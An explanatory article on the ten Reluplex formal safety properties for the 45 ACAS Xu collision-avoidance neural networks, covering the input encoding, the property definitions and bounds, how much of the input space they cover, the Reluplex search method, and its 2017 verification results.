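# The ten Reluplex safety properties for the ACAS Xu networks and their use as a benchmark

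## What is ACAS Xu, and what do its 45 neural networks compute?

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that tracks nearby traffic and advises how to steer clear when another aircraft comes too close. An early prototype stored its advice in a numeric table too large for the computers that aircraft usually carry, so researchers at Stanford University and MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained 45 small neural networks to replace it. The networks did well in simulations, but these could not show that the advice was sensible in every situation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore wrote ten formal properties that the networks should satisfy and checked them with a program, also named Reluplex. The ten properties, φ1 to φ10, became a standard test for programs that verify neural networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early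 Prototype is Unsafe*, credit the analysis of ACAS Xu with starting a large body of research.

### The task and the table

Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems that includes ACAS Xa for manned aircraft and ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft. The ownship is the aircraft that receives the advice, and the intruder is the aircraft it must avoid.

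The prototype behind the 45 networks gives only horizontal advice (turn left, turn right, or carry on). EUROCAE later published requirements for operational equipment in *Minimum Operational Performance Standard (MOPS) for ACAS Xu* (2020). *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) describes a later version that also advises climbs and descents, using lookup tables totaling 5 GB. The networks therefore represent the turning logic of an early version, and proving a property of them does not prove it for the standardized product.

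To produce the table, its designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action moves the situation to a new state with some probability and outcomes have numerical values. Collisions carry a large penalty and needless alerts a small one. Dynamic programming then computes a score for each possible advisory in every state, measuring how well the encounter can be expected to go from there. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the resulting table fills hundreds of gigabytes. Dropping states in areas where the scores vary smoothly shrinks it by a factor of 180, to 120 million states with five scores each. Those 600 million numbers still take up over 2 GB. Older avionics hardware has no formal size limit, but the paper gives under 120 MB as a comfortable size, and certifying new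 hardware is slow and expensive.

Julian, Lopez and colleagues were the first to propose using a neural network, in *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2016). They also tried merging similar parts of the table, which reduced it to between 173 and 813 MB, depending on how much error they tolerated. A single network with 600,000 parameters needed 2.4 MB.

The best and second-best advisories in a state often have nearly equal scores, so a network can approximate all the scores well and still rank the wrong advisory first. Trained with an ordinary squared-error penalty, the network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time. An asymmetric penalty, heavier for errors that tend to swap the order, raised this to between 90 and 94 percent. The network's top-ranked advisory still differed from the table's in about 2 percent of all states,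 or roughly 2.5 million. Even so, in 1.5 million simulated encounters the network produced slightly fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, apparently because a smooth function interpolates better between grid points.

### The seven quantities of an encounter

Seven quantities describe an encounter. The ranges below come from MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, which documents a current software example. The largest distance, 60,760 feet, is ten nautical miles.

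| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance from ownship to intruder | feet | 0 to 60,760 |
| θ | direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | radians | −π to π |
| v_own | speed of the ownship | feet per second | 100 to 1,200 |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | feet per second | 0 to 1,200 |
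| τ | time until vertical separation is lost | seconds | 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 |
| a_prev | previous advisory | none | one of the five advisories |

Both angles, θ and ψ, increase counter-clockwise. An intruder is dead ahead when θ = 0, on the left when θ is positive, and on the right when θ is negative. The two aircraft point the same way when ψ = 0 and in nearly opposite directions when ψ is close to π or −π.

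The five advisories are clear-of-conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. COC means no turn is needed. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn by 3.0.

One of the encounters in the MathWorks example shows how the quantities fit together. The intruder starts 43,736 feet away, directly to the left (θ = π/2), with ψ = −0.43, which means that its nose points about 25 degrees to the right of the ownship's heading. It flies at 1,050 feet per second and the ownship at about 955. If both hold their course they collide after 100 seconds. With τ = 0 and a previous advisory of COC, the network's output at the start is COC, because the distance is still large. As the gap shrinks the output changes to weak right, then to strong right, and just before the collision to strong left. (The example holds the previous advisory at COC throughout,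 although in flight it would change as soon as the first turn advisory came.)

### Why there are 45 networks

The single network of 2016 was small, but Julian and colleagues found that it took about 50 times as long to run as a table lookup, and a real system may have to handle up to 30 intruders within the one second between advisories. They therefore split the training data by previous advisory and by τ, and trained a separate small network on each part. Five previous advisories and nine values of τ give 45 networks. Only one has to run for a given state, and the running time fell to just below that of the table. Katz and colleagues put the memory for all 45 networks at less than 3 MB.

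Both τ and the previous advice strongly affect the new advice. A larger τ means more time before the aircraft are at the same height, so the area around the ownship in which the system advises a strong turn shrinks. A previous right turn makes the system favor further right turns, because advice that keeps reversing is of little use.

The name N(x,y) stands for the network with the x-th previous advisory and the y-th value of τ. The advisories come in the order COC, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right, and the times in the order given in the table above. So N(2,3) is the network for a previous advisory of weak left and τ = 5 seconds, and N(1,1) is the one for a previous COC and no time left at all. The network files carry the same two numbers in the same order: MathWorks gives the file numbered 3_2 as the one for weak right and τ = 1 second. (The general description on that page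 has the order reversed, but the example agrees with the Reluplex paper.)

### Inside one network

The choice of network fixes τ and the previous advisory, so each network takes only the other five quantities as inputs. It returns five scores, one per advisory. It has six hidden layers of 50 units each, 300 in total.

Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU (rectified linear unit):

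ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A positive sum passes through unchanged, and the unit is then active. A negative sum becomes zero, and the unit is inactive. Written for a whole layer at a time, with x for the (suitably scaled) inputs and y for the scores, the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), …, h₆ = ReLU(W₆h₅ + b₆), y = W₇h₆ + b₇

where the matrices W and the vectors b hold the numbers fixed in training. There are 13,305 such numbers per network and just under 600,000 in all 45, about as many as in the single network of 2016.

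The network recommends the advisory with the lowest score, so "the score for COC is not minimal" means that the network does not recommend clear-of-conflict. This convention is not universal. Julian and colleagues choose the highest score in their 2018 article, and their small networks have 45 units per layer instead of 50, so neither the formulas nor the networks in that article match the Reluplex set exactly. MathWorks multiplies the last layer by −1 so that standard software, which looks for a maximum, picks the right advisory.

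The networks compute five scores instead of a single recommendation because the full system has to combine scores before it chooses. Sensors are imprecise, so the system works from a weighted set of likely states and combines the scores for those states. When there are several intruders, it then combines scores across them too.

### What a sample of points leaves open

In one example of a head-on encounter, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead, and heading almost opposite to the ownship (ψ at least 3.10). The ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more, so the gap closes in less than a second. A network should not recommend clear-of-conflict here.

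Testing a grid of inputs cannot prove this claim. Taking 17 evenly spaced values of each of the five inputs gives about 1.4 million combinations, which a computer can run through the network quickly. Even if none of them produces COC, the tested distances are still almost 19 feet apart and the ownship speeds almost 14 feet per second apart, with infinitely many untested encounters between any two neighbouring points. A finer grid narrows these gaps without closing them, and a hundred values per input already requires ten billion runs for one claim about one network.

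Testing a dense enough grid of encounters would work if the scores changed slowly enough between neighboring points, but someone would have to prove that they do at every point of the region.

The original table can be checked exhaustively. It holds 120 million states, and an encounter that falls between grid points gets the scores of the nearest one, so a program that goes through every state covers every possible input. The networks avoid the table's 2 GB of storage, but they cannot be checked this way. Katz and colleagues note that the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work cannot rule out faults in a continuous function. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, make the same point about simulation in general.

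Sampling is far from worthless, though. A single point at which the network does recommend COC refutes the claim for good.

### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

A property consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the outputs must meet for every input in that region. In the head-on case, the region is all encounters within the five ranges, and the condition is that COC does not have the lowest score. A counterexample is an input in the region whose outputs break the condition. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample.

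Verifiers usually search for a counterexample to the property. They return UNSAT (unsatisfiable) if none exists, which means the property holds, and SAT (satisfiable) if they find one, which means the property fails.

A program can rule out infinitely many inputs by dividing them into a finite number of cases. Consider a small network with one input x, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and an output y that is their sum. Suppose the property is that y is at most 1 for every x between −1 and 1. If x is zero or positive, only the first unit can contribute and y = x, so a counterexample would need x to be both at most 1 and greater than 1. If x is negative, only the second unit contributes and y = −x, which leads to the same contradiction. These two cases cover the whole region, so no counterexample exists and the answer is UNSAT. Now suppose the property is that y is at least 0.1 on the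 same region. Samples at −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 all pass, but case analysis gives the counterexample x = 0, where y = 0, so the answer is SAT.

Once we know which units are active, a ReLU network is a linear function, and linear problems are easy to solve. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many never occur in a given input region, and a good verifier rules out most of the rest many at a time. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every NP-complete problem.

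A verifier is sound if its proofs are correct, so an UNSAT answer means that no counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches a decision, given enough time. Random testing can find a counterexample but can never return UNSAT. A program that stops without an answer whenever a rough estimate of the outputs is inconclusive can be sound without being complete. Soundness matters more for UNSAT than for SAT, because anyone can confirm a SAT answer by running the network on the input that the verifier reports, while an UNSAT answer comes with no input to try.

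All of these definitions concern open-loop properties, which are properties of a single evaluation of a single network. A closed-loop question asks whether an aircraft that follows the advice for a minute or two stays clear of the intruder. This is harder to answer because every turn changes the geometry and every new advisory changes which network is used. Bak and Tran observe that most work on ACAS Xu has been about open-loop properties.

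## What do the ten properties require, and how do they follow from the table?

Writing an open-loop property requires knowing the right output. Neural networks rarely come with a specification, because they learn from examples. The ACAS Xu networks are an exception, since they replace a lookup table whose advice engineers had already studied.

Katz and colleagues wrote properties about broad features of the table's advice that a good replacement should keep. The most direct property, that a network recommend the same advisory as the table in every state, would fail because the single network of 2016 already differed from the table in about 2 percent of states. It would also rule out some improvements. Julian and colleagues show two simulated encounters in which their networks departed from the table, once by alerting seven seconds earlier and once by turning the other way. Both times the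 ownship avoided a near mid-air collision.

### Reading expectations off a map of the advice

Katz and colleagues illustrate the idea with a top-down map of a head-on encounter, for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of COC. Each pixel is a possible position of the intruder relative to the ownship, and its color shows the best advisory for that position. The heading and the two speeds are the same across the map. The advisories form regions, with strong turns around the ownship and COC farther away.

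Within each region the advice should be consistent, which a map of sampled points cannot prove. Katz and colleagues therefore set out to prove properties in three categories:

- The system does not give unnecessary turning advisories.
- Alerting regions are uniform and contain no inconsistent alerts.
- Strong alerts do not appear for high values of τ.

All three fit how the table was made. Needless alerts are penalized, so a turn should appear only where it lowers the risk of collision. Most of the table's penalties spread to nearby states and make the scores change smoothly, which favors solid regions over scattered patches. A sharp turn has little benefit when τ is high.

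The content of the ten properties suggests that φ1, φ2, φ6 and φ10 concern unnecessary turns; φ3, φ4, φ5 and φ9 concern uniform alerts; and φ7 and φ8 concern high τ. The paper itself does not assign the properties to these categories.

Properties of this kind depend on what the network's inputs and outputs represent. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls them domain-specific and names ACAS Xu as their best illustration. By contrast, local robustness, which Katz and colleagues also tested, can be specified without knowing anything about aircraft. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it recommends the same advisory at every input x′ whose coordinates all lie within δ of those of x. A network can meet this condition and still be consistently wrong around x, whereas φ5, for example, names the advisory that the network must give.

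### From an expectation to a box of inputs

φ1 starts from a simple expectation: if the intruder is far away and barely moving while the ownship flies fast, COC should not get a bad score. To make this checkable, Katz and colleagues had to put numbers on "far away", "barely moving" and "fast". They required a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet (about 9.2 nautical miles), an intruder speed of at most 60 feet per second and an ownship speed of at least 1,145. The odd distance becomes a round number once it is on the scale that the networks use internally.

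They put no limits on the two angles, so the intruder may be in any direction and may point in any direction. Together with the ends of the input ranges, this gives a five-dimensional box:

55,947.691 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760
−π ≤ θ ≤ π
−π ≤ ψ ≤ π
1,145 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200
0 ≤ v_int ≤ 60

The gap closes fastest if the two aircraft fly straight at each other at 1,200 and 60 feet per second. Even then they take at least 44 seconds to meet, so there is little reason for COC to score very badly in the table.

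The output condition is that the score for COC is at most 1,500. Writing y_COC for that score, the property is

y_COC ≤ 1,500 for every input in the box.

A counterexample is therefore an input in the box with y_COC > 1,500.

The other properties compare scores with each other. In φ3, COC must not have the lowest score, so a counterexample must satisfy four inequalities at once, with y_COC no greater than the score of each turn. In φ5, strong right must have the lowest score, so a counterexample needs only one other advisory with a lower score. A verifier can check φ5 with four separate searches, one for each competing advisory.

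### Where the bounds came from

Katz and colleagues did not document how they chose the bounds. Their appendix gives the regions without explaining why φ3 begins at 1,500 feet rather than 1,000, or why φ6 leaves out exactly 0.7 radians on either side of dead ahead. Julian and colleagues explain in their article how the table behaves, but they do not derive any of the ten regions.

The speed limits in φ1 select exactly the fastest 5 percent of the ownship's range and the slowest 5 percent of the intruder's, so the region looks like a corner of the input space. The ownship limit, 1,145 feet per second, is slightly above the speed of sound at sea level, which makes these encounters unusual for an unmanned aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer worked on both the networks and the Reluplex paper, so the expectations presumably reflect close knowledge of the table.

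*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), which also studies ACAS Xu networks, reports that domain experts supplied its cut-points, meaning valid and important values for each input. The Reluplex paper mentions no such list for its ten properties.

It also does not report whether the table itself satisfies them. That would be easy to check by going through the table's states. Without such a check, the ten properties are expectations about the table, some better supported than others.

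### The ten definitions

In the table below, distances are in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. π stands for 3.141592, as in the paper. An input without a stated bound can take any value in its range.

| Property | Plain meaning | Input bounds | Output condition | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | With a distant and much slower intruder, the score for COC stays below a fixed limit | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score is at most 1,500 | all 45 |
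| φ2 | With a distant and much slower intruder, COC is never the worst advisory | ρ ≥ 55,947.691; v_own ≥ 1,145; v_int ≤ 60 | COC score is not the highest | N(x,y) for x ≥ 2 and all y (36) |
| φ3 | With an intruder directly ahead and oncoming, the network does not recommend COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ ≥ 3.10; v_own ≥ 980; v_int ≥ 960 | COC score is not the lowest | all except N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) (42) |
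| φ4 | With a slower intruder directly ahead and flying the same way, the network does not recommend COC | 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800; −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06; ψ = 0; v_own ≥ 1,000; 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | COC score is not the lowest | all except N(1,7), N(1,8), N(1,9) (42) |
| φ5 | With a near intruder approaching from the left, the network recommends strong right | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400; 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 | strong right has the lowest score | N(1,1) |
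| φ6 | With an intruder sufficiently far away, the network recommends COC | 12,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62,000; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N(1,1) |
| φ7 | With a large vertical separation, the network never recommends a strong turn | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ π; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | neither strong right nor strong left has the lowest score | N(1,9) |
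| φ8 | With a large vertical separation and a previous weak left, the network recommends COC or weak left | 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π; −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1; 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC or weak left has the lowest score | N(2,9) |
| φ9 | A nearby intruder makes the network recommend strong left even after a weak right | 2,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7,000; −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 150; 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 150 | strong left has the lowest score | N(3,3) |
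| φ10 | With a far away intruder, the network recommends COC | 36,000 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760; 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π; −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01; 900 ≤ v_own ≤ 1,200; 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1,200 | COC has the lowest score | N(4,5) |

φ1 to φ4 cover many networks each, while φ5 to φ10 cover one each. Counting every pair of a property and a network gives 45 + 36 + 42 + 42 + 6 = 171 checks. Later users of the set often drop the exclusions. According to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), the report on a yearly contest between verifiers, the contest checks φ1 to φ4 on all 45 networks, which brings the total to 186.

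A proof of a property covers only the inputs within its bounds, which are narrower than its plain meaning. φ6 covers only distant intruders that fly within 0.3 degrees of the direction opposite to the ownship's and are at least 40 degrees away from dead ahead, although its plain meaning suggests every distant intruder. In φ5, the phrase "approaching from the left" suggests crossing traffic, but the bounds describe an intruder that flies almost parallel to the ownship in the opposite direction.

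### A penalty for ending an alert too early

A penalty in the table helps explain several of these choices. Julian and colleagues found that the table adds a penalty to COC when the previous advisory was a turn and the two aircraft would pass within 4,000 feet of each other if both flew straight. This keeps the system from ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course for a collision.

The projected miss distance follows from the five inputs. Put the ownship at the origin, flying along the first axis. The intruder's velocity relative to the ownship then has the components

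u = v_int cos ψ − v_own and w = v_int sin ψ.

The aircraft are closest at time

t = −ρ (u cos θ + w sin θ) / (u² + w²),

and their distance at that time is

d = √((ρ cos θ + t u)² + (ρ sin θ + t w)²).

If t is negative, the aircraft are already moving apart and the closest approach is the present distance.

Julian and colleagues describe this penalty in an article on slightly different networks. It is undocumented whether the Reluplex networks were trained on scores that included the penalty, so any explanation that relies on it is an inference.

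### φ1 and φ2: a distant, slow intruder

φ1 and φ2 use the same box, but their output conditions are independent of each other. If COC scores 1,400 and the four turns score between 10 and 40, φ1 holds and φ2 fails, because COC is within the limit and is still the worst option. If COC scores 1,600 and weak left scores 1,700, φ2 holds and φ1 fails.

Neither property requires the network to recommend COC. If COC scores 20, weak left 10 and the other three advisories 30, both properties hold, but the network advises a weak left turn to avoid a nearly stationary object nine miles away.

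φ1 also appears to be very loose. Julian and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 18 for the scores in their table, and COC scores close to zero for distant intruders where the penalty does not apply. If the Reluplex networks use a similar scale, the limit of 1,500 is more than 80 standard deviations from an ordinary score. φ1 would then rule out wildly wrong outputs and little else.

Katz and colleagues posed φ2 only for x of 2 or more, the networks whose previous advisory was a turn. They give no reason, but the likely one is that the system tends to repeat its previous advisory. That makes COC unlikely to be the worst option after a previous COC, but the outcome is less obvious after a turn, when the tendency works against COC.

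φ2 failed on most of these networks, and Katz and colleagues later judged the failures acceptable because of the same tendency. A preference for repeating a turn explains why that turn can beat COC. It does not fully explain why COC would score worse than all four turns, including turns in the other direction.

The penalty for ending alerts early could fill this gap, because it worsens the score for COC without changing the scores for the turns. The box for φ2 includes intruders directly ahead. At these distances, a stationary intruder within about four degrees of dead ahead has a projected miss distance below 4,000 feet. Julian and colleagues also found that a network trained on scores with this penalty reproduced the penalty badly, especially far from the ownship. The network's COC scores had large errors across the map, and the φ2 region lies at the map's far edge.

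### φ3 and φ4: an intruder directly ahead

In φ3 the intruder is flying toward the ownship, and in φ4 the ownship is catching up with the intruder. The system must alert when an intruder is close, and each property states this general requirement for a specific geometry.

The projected miss distance is under 150 feet everywhere in the φ3 region and under 110 feet in the φ4 region. If the aircraft are also about to reach the same height, COC would be plainly wrong. But φ3 is an odd test of whether the advice would prevent a collision, because the aircraft meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn changes the heading by under three degrees and moves the ownship about 20 feet to the side. The property makes more sense as a test that no spot of COC appears in the middle of a region of alerts. φ4 leaves more time, between 3 and 9 seconds.

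Both properties leave out N(1,7), N(1,8) and N(1,9), again without a stated reason. These are the networks for a previous COC and a τ of 60, 80 and 100 seconds. They were probably left out because COC is the right advice there, since the aircraft will pass each other within seconds and will not reach the same height for at least another minute.

The penalty for ending alerts early may explain why the networks with the same values of τ and a previous turn were not excluded. The aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart, so their projected miss distance is below 4,000 feet and the penalty always applies after a turn. If the networks learned from scores that included the penalty, they should therefore not choose COC even at τ = 100.

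The exact cut-off remains unexplained. At τ = 40 the aircraft also pass each other long before they reach the same height, yet N(1,6), the network for a previous COC and τ = 40, must not recommend COC. The table may include a safety margin because either aircraft can change its rate of climb and shorten the real τ, but the paper does not discuss this.

When a later test adds the three missing networks, a counterexample on one of them may be perfectly sensible advice.

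The heading bound in φ3, ψ ≥ 3.10, covers only headings up to 2.4 degrees to one side of exactly opposite. Headings slightly to the other side have values close to −π and fall outside the region, although the encounter is almost the same.

### φ5 to φ10: one network each

Each remaining property describes a situation tied to one previous advisory and one value of τ, which is probably why each covers a single network. For instance, φ9 applies after a weak right advisory, so it makes sense only for networks with x = 3. But φ7 concerns large vertical separation in general, and Katz and colleagues posed it for only one of the five networks with τ = 100.

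**φ5** uses N(1,1), where the previous advisory is COC and no vertical separation remains. The intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, 11 to 23 degrees to the left of the ownship's nose, and flying in the opposite direction. If neither aircraft turns, the intruder passes about 50 to 156 feet to the ownship's left. Turning right widens that gap, and the turn should be strong because the gap is so small.

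**φ6** applies to the same network, but the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away, well off to the side or behind, and flying in the opposite direction to the ownship. On straight courses, the aircraft come no closer than about 7,700 feet, and if the intruder is already behind the ownship, the distance only grows. The network should therefore advise COC even with no vertical separation.

The upper limit for ρ in φ6 is 62,000 feet, although the input range ends at 60,760 feet in φ7 and φ10. The paper does not explain the difference. If the training data stopped at 60,760 feet, training did not determine how the network behaves in the last 1,240 feet. A proof of φ6 over the larger region still covers the smaller one. A counterexample above 60,760 feet would mean little, because the network would never receive such an input.

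**φ10** is similar to φ6, but COC is harder to obtain because N(4,5) is the network for a previous strong left and τ = 20. The tendency to repeat an advisory favors another strong left. But the intruder is at least 36,000 feet away and passes no closer than 23,000 feet, far beyond the 4,000 feet at which the penalty for ending an alert begins, so the system should let the turn end. φ10 makes a stronger claim about distant intruders than φ1 or φ2, and it avoids the difficult area directly ahead.

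**φ9** also covers a case where the previous advisory conflicts with the geometry. It applies to N(3,3), the network for a previous weak right and τ = 5. The intruder is oncoming and 8 to 23 degrees to the right of the nose, so continuing to the right would bring the ownship closer to its path. Both aircraft are slow and need at least six seconds to pass each other, by which time they have lost vertical separation. A reversal is therefore necessary, and φ9 requires the network to recommend strong left even though the table normally discourages reversals.

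**φ7** is the broadest of the ten. It covers every possible input of N(1,9), the network for a previous COC and τ = 100, and forbids both strong turns. Its support is weaker than its simple wording suggests, because Julian and colleagues observe only that the region of strong alerts shrinks as τ grows, not that it disappears. If the table lists a strong turn for even one state with a previous COC and τ = 100, a network could violate φ7 by copying the table correctly.

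**φ8** uses N(2,9), where τ is again 100 but the previous advisory is weak left. The intruder is behind the ownship on the right, within 45 degrees of directly behind, and flies in nearly the same direction. A gentle left turn leads away from it. The system could continue that turn or end it, but has no reason to tighten it or reverse toward the intruder's side. Katz and colleagues found an input at which the network breaks the property and disagrees with the table, a comparison that is not on record for φ7.

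### How much of the input space the properties cover

φ7 covers the full input box, which has a width of 60,760 for ρ, 2π for each angle, 1,100 for v_own and 1,200 for v_int. Dividing the width of each interval in a property by the full width for that input, and multiplying the five results, gives the share of the input space that the property covers.

For φ1 the distance interval is 60,760 − 55,947.691 = 4,812.309 feet wide, or 7.92 percent of the full range. Both angles are free, and each speed interval covers 5 percent. The share is

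0.0792 × 1 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.000198,

or about 0.02 percent. The same calculation for the others, with φ6 cut off at 60,760 feet, gives these values:

| Property | ρ | θ | ψ | v_own | v_int | Share of input space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1, φ2 | 0.0792 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| φ3 | 0.00494 | 0.0191 | 0.00662 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| φ4 | 0.00494 | 0.0191 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.0833 | 0 |
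| φ5 | 0.00247 | 0.0318 | 0.000796 | 0.273 | 0.333 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| φ6 | 0.803 | 0.777 | 0.000796 | 1 | 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| φ7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| φ8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.0318 | 0.545 | 0.5 | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| φ9 | 0.0823 | 0.0414 | 0.00159 | 0.0455 | 0.125 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| φ10 | 0.408 | 0.389 | 0.00159 | 0.273 | 0.5 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

φ3 covers about 2.5 parts in 100 million. On a map, its intruder positions form a patch about 300 feet long and 200 feet wide. φ4 has no volume at all, because it fixes ψ at exactly zero. A proof of φ4 is valid for an intruder on precisely the same heading as the ownship and leaves open what happens if the headings differ by a thousandth of a degree.

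These shares treat every combination of inputs as equally likely, which is not true of real traffic. They also don't measure importance, since a small region close to the ownship can matter more than a large one far away. They do show how much of the input space the properties leave unconstrained. For 40 of the 45 networks, at most φ1 to φ4 apply, so about 99.98 percent of the inputs carry no condition. For N(1,7) and N(1,8), the original set contains only φ1, which limits the size of one score but does not restrict which advisory the network recommends.

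## What did Reluplex prove and refute in 2017?

Reluplex proved the property for 130 of the 171 property-network pairs, found counterexamples for 36, and ran out of time on the other 5. According to Katz and colleagues, earlier programs for verifying neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units.

### How Reluplex searches for a counterexample

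Every intermediate value in a counterexample must follow from the network's weights and ReLU functions. Apart from the ReLU functions, all the conditions a counterexample must meet are linear.

The simplex method, a standard algorithm of linear programming, can decide whether a set of linear conditions has a solution. It starts from some assignment of values, picks a variable that is outside its bounds, moves it back inside, and adjusts others so that the equations still hold. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move within its own bounds to bring it back, the conditions have no solution.

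ReLU functions do not fit this scheme, because each one offers two alternatives. Splitting all of them into cases at the start would give up to 2³⁰⁰ linear problems. Reluplex (the name combines ReLU and simplex) puts the splitting off for as long as it can. It uses two variables for each hidden unit, one for the weighted sum that goes in and one for the value that comes out, and allows them to disagree for a while. The search then goes as follows:

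1. Use simplex to find values within all the bounds, ignoring the ReLU functions.
2. Pick a unit whose output does not equal the ReLU of its sum, and repair it by changing one of the two values.
3. If the repair has pushed other variables out of bounds, go back to step 1.
4. If the same unit has needed five repairs, split the problem in two. One branch assumes that the unit is active and the other that it is inactive.

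If all the conditions hold at some point, the current values are a counterexample and the answer is SAT. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the answer is UNSAT. Katz and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of five works well.

The Reluplex paper's worked example uses the same small network as the first section, with one input x, two hidden units ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and their sum y as the output. The question is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. Let p = x and q = −x be the inputs to the two hidden units, and let p′ and q′ be their outputs.

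| Step | x | p | p′ | q | q′ | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Raise y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not p′ + q′ |
| Raise p′ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p′ is not ReLU(p) |
| Raise p | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | p is not x |
| Raise x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | q is not −x |
| Lower q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

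The answer is SAT, with x = 0.5, and the search never had to split.

Reluplex also narrows the bounds of its variables as it runs, which can determine whether a unit is active or inactive without a split. Suppose x must lie between 0.2 and 1 in the same network. Then p is always positive, so the first unit is active, and q is always negative, so the second is inactive. The remaining problem is purely linear. In the ACAS Xu runs, Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting on about 10 percent of the units, or roughly 30, the bounds determined the states of all the others.

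Reluplex also saves work by tracing contradictions back to the splits that caused them. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but already follows from the first five, Reluplex can undo splits 8, 7 and 6 at once instead of exploring their alternatives.

Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, call this approach lazy splitting. They add that using 45 small networks instead of one large one made verification easier, although the designers had done this because of hardware limits. In their first experiments, networks with many narrow layers were generally easier to verify than networks with a few wide ones.

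### The results

The table below gives Katz and colleagues' results for the ten properties, with the average time per network calculated from their totals. Depth is the maximum number of nested splits, averaged over the networks in that row.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time (seconds) | Average per network | Depth | Total splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1 | 41 | UNSAT | 394,517 | 2 h 40 min | 47 | 1,522,384 |
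| φ1 | 4 | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| φ2 | 1 | UNSAT | 463 | 8 min | 55 | 88,388 |
| φ2 | 35 | SAT | 82,419 | 39 min | 44 | 284,515 |
| φ3 | 42 | UNSAT | 28,156 | 11 min | 22 | 52,080 |
| φ4 | 42 | UNSAT | 12,475 | 5 min | 21 | 23,940 |
| φ5 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,355 | 5 h 23 min | 46 | 58,914 |
| φ6 | 1 | UNSAT | 180,288 | 50 h 5 min | 50 | 548,496 |
| φ7 | 1 | timeout | – | – | – | – |
| φ8 | 1 | SAT | 40,102 | 11 h 8 min | 69 | 116,697 |
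| φ9 | 1 | UNSAT | 99,634 | 27 h 41 min | 48 | 227,002 |
| φ10 | 1 | UNSAT | 19,944 | 5 h 32 min | 49 | 88,520 |

The runs that finished took just over ten days of computing in total. φ1 took 45 percent of that time, and φ6, which was checked on only one network, took another 21 percent. φ3 and φ4 make up almost half of the 171 pairs but took less than 5 percent of the time.

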